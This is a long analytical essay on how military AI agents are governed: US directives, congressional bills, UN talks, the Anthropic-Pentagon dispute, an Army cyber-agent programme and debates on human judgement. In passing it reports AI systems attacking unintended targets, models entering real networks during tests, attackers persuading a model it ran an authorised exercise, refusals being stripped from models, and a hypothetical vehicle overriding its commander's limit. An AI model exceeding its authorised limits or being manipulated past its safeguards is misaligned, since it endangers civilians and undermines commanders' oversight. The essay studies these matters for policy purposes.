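- Senior review. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times.
- Limits on each attack. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.
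- Testing. Tests must be realistic, allow for an enemy who adapts, and include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior".
- Changes. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them.

Weapons that don't need senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against incoming weapons and other objects. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

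The rule on changes could matter a great deal for agent teams. The Pentagon's Swarm Forge project seeks drones that can change their target types mid-mission. Unless the senior officials had approved every type beforehand, a change could take the drones outside their approval, and nobody could convene a new review mid-flight.

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that aren't weapons. It also binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

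### Pressure to move faster

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created Agent Network and set the direction for later policy. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. He also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts so that suppliers can't add their own restrictions. The strategy directs the department's staff but does not change the law of armed conflict.

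The June presidential memorandum also calls for rapid adoption, but it requires that AI systems be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. Commanders remain accountable at every level. The definition of controllability covers AI in general, so it could apply to agents that the weapons directive leaves out. But the memorandum gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it.

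The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further and suggests that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. According to NDTV, the doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

Existing guidelines don't always shape what engineers build. In October 2026 Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The survey covered six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least first steps toward following them. But four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether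 anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The staffing shortfall is harder to dismiss. By February 2026, the Pentagon had filled three of the 10 posts it had authorised in the division that helps to teach these principles.

### What Congress may add

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would write the directive's review process into law and specify what human judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

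The committee's bill would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would set up a database of failures and near misses. The database would be useful for agent teams, whose failures are hard to predict. The bill is weak on enforcement because it relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check systems under realistic conditions, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

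None of these provisions was law by mid-November. The House had passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, and the Senate had not taken up the committee's version. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027, both bills expire, and work starts again under new Democratic majorities.

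### Britain, NATO and China

British policy is broader in scope than the American directive. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI, known as JSP 936, cover AI across defence, including software that only advises. Each part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Britain also opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as open to interpretation as the American one. Unlike the United States, Britain has joined the 1977 Protocol, so Article 36 binds it by treaty.

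In 2021, NATO members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. The principles apply to AI in general, including decision support, but they are a political commitment that each member enforces at home.

China has also joined the Protocol. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as having five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. For example, it wouldn't cover a drone team that an operator can recall. China has published no detailed counterpart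 to Directive 3000.09, so it is hard to tell what its commanders must approve.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

In early September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether it would be binding. To agree, they accepted a weaker text. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day. The text lost requirements that these weapons work predictably and reliably, that users take ethical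 considerations into account, and that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack.

The account comes from unnamed people who knew about the closed session, and the American and Russian governments didn't comment. If the account is right, the United States helped remove safeguards that resemble parts of its own directive, as the Post noted. A government may accept a rule at home, where it can change or waive it, but refuse to be bound by it internationally.

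The rule on checking targets was the most useful of the three for agent teams because it applied to the step at which software hands a target to a person, which a definition based only on the weapon can miss. A 2025 draft had also described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components. That wording could cover several agents that find, choose and attack a target together, even if they are in different machines.

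#### The November review conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva from November 16 to 20 to decide what to do with the text. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Ukraine, which has used cooperating drones in combat, was among the states that supported or could accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

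The conference reached a compromise early on November 21 after a night of argument. The expert group has two years to draw up an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and noted that 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations.

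The compromise commits countries to write something, which earlier mandates did not. But the opponents can still block a binding result in 2028, and they have already removed a lot from a text in one day.

Some observers and former military officers therefore want states to prepare for talks outside the consensus system, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions took this route in 1997 and 2008. Such talks could produce stronger rules sooner, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty and would probably stay out of a new one too.

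### REAIM and the Red Cross

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers military uses of AI beyond weapons as well. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, Reuters reported. The declaration's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Supporters included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The United States had endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024, along with about 60 other countries.

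The declaration isn't binding, so the missing signatures have no legal effect. But they show that the two countries with the most advanced military AI won't publicly accept even broad principles they could interpret for themselves.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limits all other autonomous weapons. But it has not asked for a ban on decision-support systems, and accepts that they could help commanders protect civilians, for instance by gathering information about who is near a target.

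The position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), set out for the UN Secretary-General in 2025, is that AI systems must support human decisions and not replace them. People must make the legal judgements themselves, which requires time to think, an understanding of how the system reached its output, and other sources to check it against. The ICRC therefore warns against using AI simply to speed decisions up. This position fits the experiments on supervision better than a requirement that only promises a human in the loop, because it addresses what that person is able to do. However, a state can ignore the position without breaking any treaty.

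### A chain of three agents

The gap in these rules is easiest to see in a hypothetical attack in which three agents work for an American headquarters. The first decides where unarmed surveillance drones fly, the second interprets their pictures, and the third ranks targets and suggests weapons.

At six in the morning, the first agent sends a drone over a warehouse, then moves it to a more urgent task after five minutes. The second agent reports that the warehouse contains a weapons workshop and no civilians. The third puts the warehouse at the top of its list and recommends a missile. At half past eight, after 30 people have arrived for work at a bakery in the same building, an officer reads the summary and approves the strike.

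No agent made an obvious mistake. The report of no civilians was true when the drone left, and the ranking followed from it. The officer made the decision, as policy requires. But the first agent had determined what the officer could know, and the summary did not show that the information was two and a half hours old.

| Rule | What it reaches in this attack |
|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | The people who planned and approved the strike, and the state |
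| Legal review of weapons | The missile, and the agents only on a broad reading |
| Directive 3000.09 | The missile, which needs no senior review because an operator approved its target |
| British rules on dependable AI, if a British headquarters ran the agents | All three agents |
| UN text after the September changes | No duty for a person to check a target that AI identified |

The law of armed conflict already covers this case. The officer had to do everything feasible to verify the target, which included a second look if a drone was free. But that duty applies on the day of the attack. It doesn't require anyone to test the first agent beforehand, or require the agent to display the time of its last observation.

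Whether Directive 3000.09 covers the agents is debatable. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that use autonomy to cue targets to operators or to prioritise selected targets, which is close to what the second and third agents do. A lawyer could argue that these two are part of the weapon system, but another could reply that the missile works without them and that the directive excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons. The directive is least likely to cover the first agent, which only directs unarmed drones.

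If a commander let the third agent launch missiles without approval, the agents and the missile together would be an autonomous weapon and need senior review. Changing a single setting can therefore move the same software from almost no weapons oversight to the strictest kind.

#### Widening the definition

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes applying the term "autonomous weapon" to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other machines. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that directs it. A narrow definition would leave that software outside the directive's testing and accountability rules.

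This would settle the case of the agent that launches missiles by itself, but not the bakery case, because an officer intervened. CSIS also suggests that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include all three agents, but perhaps also one that schedules fuel deliveries to a bomber base. Requiring six senior approvals for every such agent would overwhelm the reviewers. Just Security argues for tightening the existing categories, partly because people confuse them with the looser idea of "agentic warfare".

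A narrower fix would leave the definition of a weapon alone and set requirements for any agent that affects the choice of target. Each agent would have to show how old its information is, record what it left out and report any uncertainty. The Senate committee's requirement to keep targeting data and logic is a start, if Congress applies it to advisory software. A timestamp in the officer's summary might have helped the people in the bakery, though records alone would not have.

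### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can use a contract to prohibit uses of its product that the law allows. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude it from defence work.

Courts have ruled differently on two versions of the designation, which rest on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending in late October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon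 issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government is reasonably concerned that a company could switch off military agents in the middle of an operation. A commander can't depend on such agents, and voters don't choose the company's directors. The June memorandum therefore requires that no supplier be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

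A secret ability to disable a model differs from an open contract condition, which a buyer can read and reject before depending on the product. Anthropic's condition on weapons also went beyond the law. US policy permits autonomous weapons once they pass review, so "any lawful use" includes them. If suppliers can't set limits, only the government's limits remain, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its directive on autonomous weapons by itself.

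The appeals court decided whether the government could make the designation. It did not rule on whether language-model agents are reliable enough to control weapons.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The directive's exclusion of cyber capabilities matters for a US Army Cyber Command programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents in which the Army told possible contractors that it wants agents that can move through an adversary's computer systems by themselves and "neutralize" targets there. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* adds that the programme's main purpose is offensive and that its public page calls for minimal human oversight.

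The documents show what the Army wants to buy. It isn't known whether a working tool exists, and Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about safeguards.

The military case for such agents is serious. Some enemy networks have no connection to the outside, so an operator can't direct software inside them. Defenders may also react faster than a person can give instructions. Disabling a computer can replace a bombing that would have killed people nearby. Operators could also set in advance what the agents attack and where. An adversary may build similar agents in any case.

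The objections concern control. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a halt to AI development, told Biddle that AI systems have knowingly attacked systems that weren't their intended targets. He called a mandate to neutralise threats incredibly dangerous. Other experts warned that an agent could pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to its target. This worry is more than theoretical, because Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, although they had been told that their surroundings were simulated.

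Older cyber weapons provide some evidence for both sides. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and was discovered in 2010, infected many other computers but did little harm to most of them because its makers had designed it to damage only particular equipment. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage. Both weapons followed fixed instructions, whereas an agent that chooses its own steps might recognise a hospital's network and avoid it, or might reach it by a route that nobody had thought to block.

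During a war, the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations that amount to attacks, which generally include those that foreseeably injure people or destroy equipment. States disagree about whether deleting data counts as an attack. In an attack, an operator would have to verify targets, weigh the harm to civilians and stop the attack if something went wrong. Stopping it would be very difficult if the agent were designed to report as little as possible. The Army could reduce the problem with a fixed list of permitted systems and a time limit after which the agent stops, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't require either for cyber agents.

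## Whether human judgement survives delegation to agents

Most rules on military AI require human judgement in some form, and the usual evidence of it is an officer's signature on a strike. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026), a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that using language-model agents to combine data from many sensors or to manage a battle makes this requirement impossible to meet, even with an officer present. She accepts that people can still make a real difference elsewhere, for instance by checking software that recognises objects for an attack drone.

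### The argument, premise by premise

Her argument has five premises:

1. Four features make language-model agents useful for these jobs: initiative, interpretation, goal-directedness and dynamic memory.
2. The same features move judgement from people to the agents.
3. The judgements that move largely determine whom a force attacks.
4. Human judgement counts only if it is a key part of the explanation and the justification for what happened.
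5. Lethal force requires human judgement that counts.

If all five are true, an armed force can't justify using these agents to prepare lethal decisions.

In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander suspects that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and tells an agent to find out which. The table applies her four features to that order:

| Feature | What the agent does | What people no longer decide |
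|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Sends another drone if the evidence is weak, and chooses when to ask a person | Whether the evidence is good enough to stop looking |
| Interpretation | Combines images, radio intercepts and patrol reports that disagree | What the conflicting evidence means |
| Goal-directedness | Splits the order into smaller goals and reorders them | What the order requires at each step |
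| Dynamic memory | Applies what it recorded on earlier missions | Which past experience is relevant |

Memory can also change how much evidence the agent requires. If it has recorded that tree shade once changed a vehicle's apparent colour, it may accept a weaker match the next time.

The fourth premise matters most. Davidovic means it as a modest test. An honest explanation of why a drone hit one truck and not another should include a person's judgement among the main reasons.

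She concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. Her paper appeared in April 2026, two months before the Pentagon launched Agent Network.

### Three objections

One objection is that people exercise their judgement beforehand, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic agrees that a person needn't decide every step. But an agent that keeps revising its sub-goals and adding to its memory can end up acting in ways far from anything its developers or commander had in mind, and their intentions then no longer explain what it did. She acknowledges that how far is too far is an open question.

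Critics could also reply that people can supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic thinks no person could follow so many decisions in real time, so another AI system would have to do it. The human supervisor would then judge whether the agents were performing as expected, not whether the truck is carrying a hostage. Her argument is convincing for live supervision. She also doubts that people could review the agents' work afterwards without AI help, but an investigator can spend days on a single strike and open the original images.

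In her summary of the paper, Davidovic responds to what she calls the most intuitive objection, that a military officer still makes the final decision. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person in good faith. A police officer has told the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but has left out a video that proves an alibi. That omission is the main explanation for the mistake.

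The comparison is good, but it reveals a gap in the argument. Prosecutors depend on the police for evidence, yet few people conclude that prosecutors can't exercise judgement. Generals have always worked from information that their staffs selected. It matters who selects the information, because the police officer had a duty to disclose the alibi and could face questions and punishment for hiding it. Davidovic's conclusion therefore depends on whether an agent can take the place of a human subordinate.

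The prosecutor could also have asked about an alibi. An officer with an hour to spare and an available drone can make a similar check, so her argument is strongest when time is short.

### Why she rejects a ban

In the summary, Davidovic calls a ban on these uses the logical implication of her argument. She doesn't pursue one because companies already build and sell such agents, and she thinks a ban without credible enforcement could become another fiction. These are reasons not to rely on a worldwide ban, but they don't make the uses acceptable. A single defence ministry could forbid its own forces to approve strikes on evidence that only an agent has selected, without waiting for a treaty.

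Her alternative has four parts:

- Governments should stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can't have any effect.
- Testers should develop new methods for these agents, including deliberate attacks and trials with mixed teams of people and machines.
- Developers should build in stronger controls, including some rules that no language model interprets.
- Where people still judge, governments should limit how far removed they may be from the outcome, and state what they are judging.

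A government could cite the first recommendation to justify dropping human approval and then ignore the other three. That would remove a check that catches some errors, even if it is imperfect. The West Point cadets, for example, rejected most of the wrong AI advice that they could compare with a picture.

### The case for delegation

Military writers who favour delegation start from what commanders already do. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits and the machine chooses the method. They argue that constant control wastes the machine's autonomy and gives the enemy a link to jam. They also reject the claim that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible, arguing that because people decide to deploy the weapon, "a chain of responsibility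 is always present".

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) proposes judging teams of people and AI the way commanders judge combat units. Commanders can't check every part of a unit, Pfaff points out, so they judge whether the whole arrangement works in its environment. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, while an enemy's next move is a mystery, and nobody can verify a prediction about it beforehand, whether it comes from an agent or a colonel. But Pfaff also warns that people who hand over mental work can lose the skill to do it, which would leave them less able to judge the whole team.

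#### A wounded soldier and a fallen tree

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their case with a fictional evacuation. A soldier needs urgent surgery, but enemy missiles make a helicopter too dangerous. The commander puts the soldier on an autonomous ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander picks the middle one for speed and concealment, and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey.

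Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time and stays within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. The detour would add 7 per cent, which on an hour-long journey is just over four minutes, when only three are permitted. The vehicle can't get its message through and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

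Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. In an evacuation it probably is, because waiting could kill the soldier. But the vehicle relaxed its commander's limit when the commander couldn't object. A weapon that did the same could widen its own permission to attack whenever an enemy jammed it. The commander could have prevented the vehicle from doing this by stating in the order what it should do if the link failed.

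Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, proposes the opposite default in an article for the Modern War Institute. If an autonomous system acts before anyone can intervene, he writes, "The commander owns the consequence but never owned the decision." He wants a mechanism outside the AI model to check permission at the moment of action. The system would pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation didn't arrive in time. Low-stakes, reversible actions, such as moving a sensor, could go ahead without approval.

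This is the most practical form of advance control in the debate, because persuading the model wouldn't open the gate. It addresses only part of Davidovic's argument, because the gate can stop a strike that nobody approved, but an officer could still approve one without knowing that the agent left out the alibi. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, agree with her that final approval comes too late, and want people's choices to guide the process earlier.

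#### The cost of waiting

Slow decisions can also kill. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that evacuating a wounded soldier in Ukraine takes 24 to 72 hours, and that one soldier needed a leg amputated after a shrapnel wound that should have been easy to treat. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. These are strong reasons to take soldiers out of danger but weaker reasons to delegate judgement to agents, because people remotely controlled the Ukrainian ground robots that held front-line positions for 45 days.

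Speed is a better argument for delegation in cyber defence. As The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* explains, an enemy's AI might exploit a software flaw within minutes, while the repair waits for a human reviewer. A repair is also usually easier to undo than a missile strike.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, makes the most far-reaching prediction. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he writes that any military that keeps people in or on the loop "will lose" once AI matches human intelligence. He expects the commander's intent to be the last order a human gives in the decisive opening battles. It would probably run to tens of thousands of pages and would have to include every moral limit, because the system would supply none itself.

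At two minutes a page, reading 20,000 pages would take 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks. Lacey expects teams of people and AI to write the document, so a commander might sign an order that agents had helped draft and no one person had read in full. That would move Davidovic's problem to an earlier stage without solving it. Lacey supports his prediction with an imagined war, which can't show that the side with human supervisors would lose a real one.

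### How far an agent resembles a subordinate

Major Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, runs dozens of agents as a hobby to search for underpriced computer hardware. "I do not use agents. I command them," he writes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). He wants the Pentagon to organise agents into units under human commanders, but agents differ from human subordinates in several ways.

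People have a shared understanding when they interpret information in compatible ways and can anticipate each other's actions without constant direction, according to Modern War Institute's *Shared Understanding at Machine Speed*. Soldiers acquire much of it through common training. Freestone's *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* explains that orders leave out many intentions, such as avoiding casualties, and that neither people nor machines can infer these from the words alone.

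A language model's training probably covers the general idea that casualties matter, but it is less likely to cover the fact that a particular commander would give up a bridge before risking the village beside it. Human subordinates misread orders too, and Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War. Repeating orders back to the commander works as a remedy for both, and the vehicle in the evacuation story does this with its mission and limits before it leaves. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that machines can achieve a functional form of shared understanding, but they base this largely on a story in which they decided how the vehicle behaved.

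An agent can't be punished as a human subordinate can, because it has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. Nichols accepts this and concludes that the commander takes on the accountability a human subordinate would have carried. Engineers can retrain an agent that fails, which may prevent a repeat, but retraining doesn't give a victim's family anyone to hold to account. The commander also has one less reason to trust an agent than a human captain, who risks prison for hiding evidence.

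**Refusal.** Soldiers must refuse a clearly unlawful order, so each person in a chain of command might stop one. Many commercial models also refuse some requests, but Nichols strips out refusals that interfere with his missions. He suggests that military engineers could do the same, then train the models on the law of war and have officials certify them. Those officials would need to test whether the models still refused an order to attack a hospital.

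Refusals aren't reliable even when engineers leave them in. Oktenli recounts a cyberattack on about 30 organisations, disclosed by an AI developer in November 2025, in which the attackers persuaded a model that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) finds that today's agents severely lack the capacity for moral decisions. People may also stop objecting. War on the Rocks describes "The AI already checked that" as one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

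A soldier who can do a hard task can usually do an easier version of it. Nichols reports that one Anthropic model completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander therefore can't assume that an agent that succeeds at a hard task will succeed at an easy one.

Copies of the same model can also fail together. Suppose every soldier has a 1 per cent chance of misreading a certain order. Among 1,000 soldiers who err independently, about ten will misread it. If 1,000 identical agents have the same error rate but always interpret the order the same way, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them will misread it, and otherwise none will. Actual copies differ somewhat because of chance and their separate memories. Copies also have an advantage, since testers can give one agent the same order a thousand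 times and repair every copy at once.

Human judgement is an imperfect standard, especially under stress. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) opens its case for human judgement with a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. Still, because of the four differences, a commander can't simply give agents the trust that a human staff has earned.

Nichols proposes pilot units of ten people each, including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer, with agents doing the rest of the work. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. But Davidovic thinks intelligence work is where human judgement disappears. The pilot units would need to restrict how their intelligence is used, because another unit could use it to choose targets.

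### When agents bargain their way to harm

Responsibility is harder to assign when no single commander directs all the agents. In an invented example, Country B's commander approves a missile strike on an arms depot beside a railway station "tonight", meaning any time between six in the evening and dawn. B's agent plans the strike for midnight, when the station is empty. The strike requires an aircraft from Country A to jam the enemy's radar, and A's agent, which another company built, must have the aircraft back by seven. The agents agree on six o'clock, when the station is busy, and the strike kills commuters.

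Neither commander chose six o'clock. A's agent had no information about the station, and B's agent gave up the safer time to get the jammer. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument about such cases, that using a machine to kill is wrong if no person can justly answer for the killing and the machine isn't a moral agent. Hepworth and colleagues would reply that people deployed both agents. That is true, but it doesn't settle which of those people should answer for the agreed time.

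| Who answers | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| B's commander | Approved the strike and could have ruled out the rush hour | Had no authority over A's agent, whose deadline caused the change |
| The states | Can compensate families without proving that any individual was guilty | May blame each other, and paying may change little for those who set up the agents |
| The developers | Determined how their agents bargain | Neither company knew about the station or controlled the other's agent |
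| Several of them | Each contributed to the result | Each can point to the others |

Nichols would hold the commander responsible, so that no human can escape blame by pointing to what an agent did. That gives one person a strong reason to set careful limits, and it is fair here because B's commander could have foreseen that a station would be busy at six. It would be much less fair if the agents had produced a result that no careful officer could have anticipated.

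The developer is more to blame if its agent ignored a limit the commander had set, or if the developer knew about a defect and said nothing.

Spreading responsibility fits how these systems work, but it can leave nobody with enough responsibility to act. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that as autonomy grows, authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and attribution becomes less clear. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that responsibility becomes diffuse when agents trigger one another's behaviour. To avoid this, *The Controllability Trap* (2026) assigns specific duties to five institutions, which is better than dividing up blame afterwards. In the station case, B's commander would answer for the hours allowed, each company for whether its agent obeys limits, and the two states for compensation.

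Records could help to enforce those duties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that lists each sub-agent separately under the system that created it. Each delegation could narrow an agent's authority but not widen it, and investigators could trace an act to a commander even after the sub-agent no longer existed. In the station case, they could trace the missile to B's commander, the jamming to A's, and the agreement on six o'clock to both.

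The two countries would therefore need a rule limiting what their agents could agree to on their own. The agents could trade fuel or flight routes freely, but a named officer would have to approve any change to the time or place of a strike and give a reason. As Annett and Giordano put it, "data citation is not moral reasoning", so a complete log of the bargaining wouldn't show that six o'clock was an acceptable time.

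### Which premises evidence can settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts and others are about what people owe one another:

| Premise | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's choice of evidence largely determines who is attacked | Empirical | Show officers the same case with different selections and count the changed decisions |
| Limits set in advance hold when the link fails | Empirical | Cut the link in trials and record which limits the agents break |
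| Waiting for people costs more lives than agents' mistakes do | Mostly empirical | Compare both on similar missions, though weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' is a moral choice |
| Human judgement must help to explain a killing | Moral | Argument about what that judgement is for |
| A commander should answer for what nobody could foresee | Moral | Argument about fairness and incentives |

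In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs), Elke Schwarz suggests starting this debate by asking whether current choices are likely to lead to a more violent future, before asking how to make weapons comply with the law. Her first question is partly factual, but trials of individual systems can't answer it. A more accurate agent could reduce the harm from each strike and still increase total harm if it made strikes easier to order.

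Davidovic lists four reasons people demand human judgement: safety, assigning responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions. Suppose careful trials showed that strikes prepared by agents would kill 20 civilians where strikes prepared by human staffs would kill 30. Someone who wants human judgement for safety should then prefer the agents, but someone who believes that only a person may decide to kill could still object, and further trials would give them no reason to change their mind.
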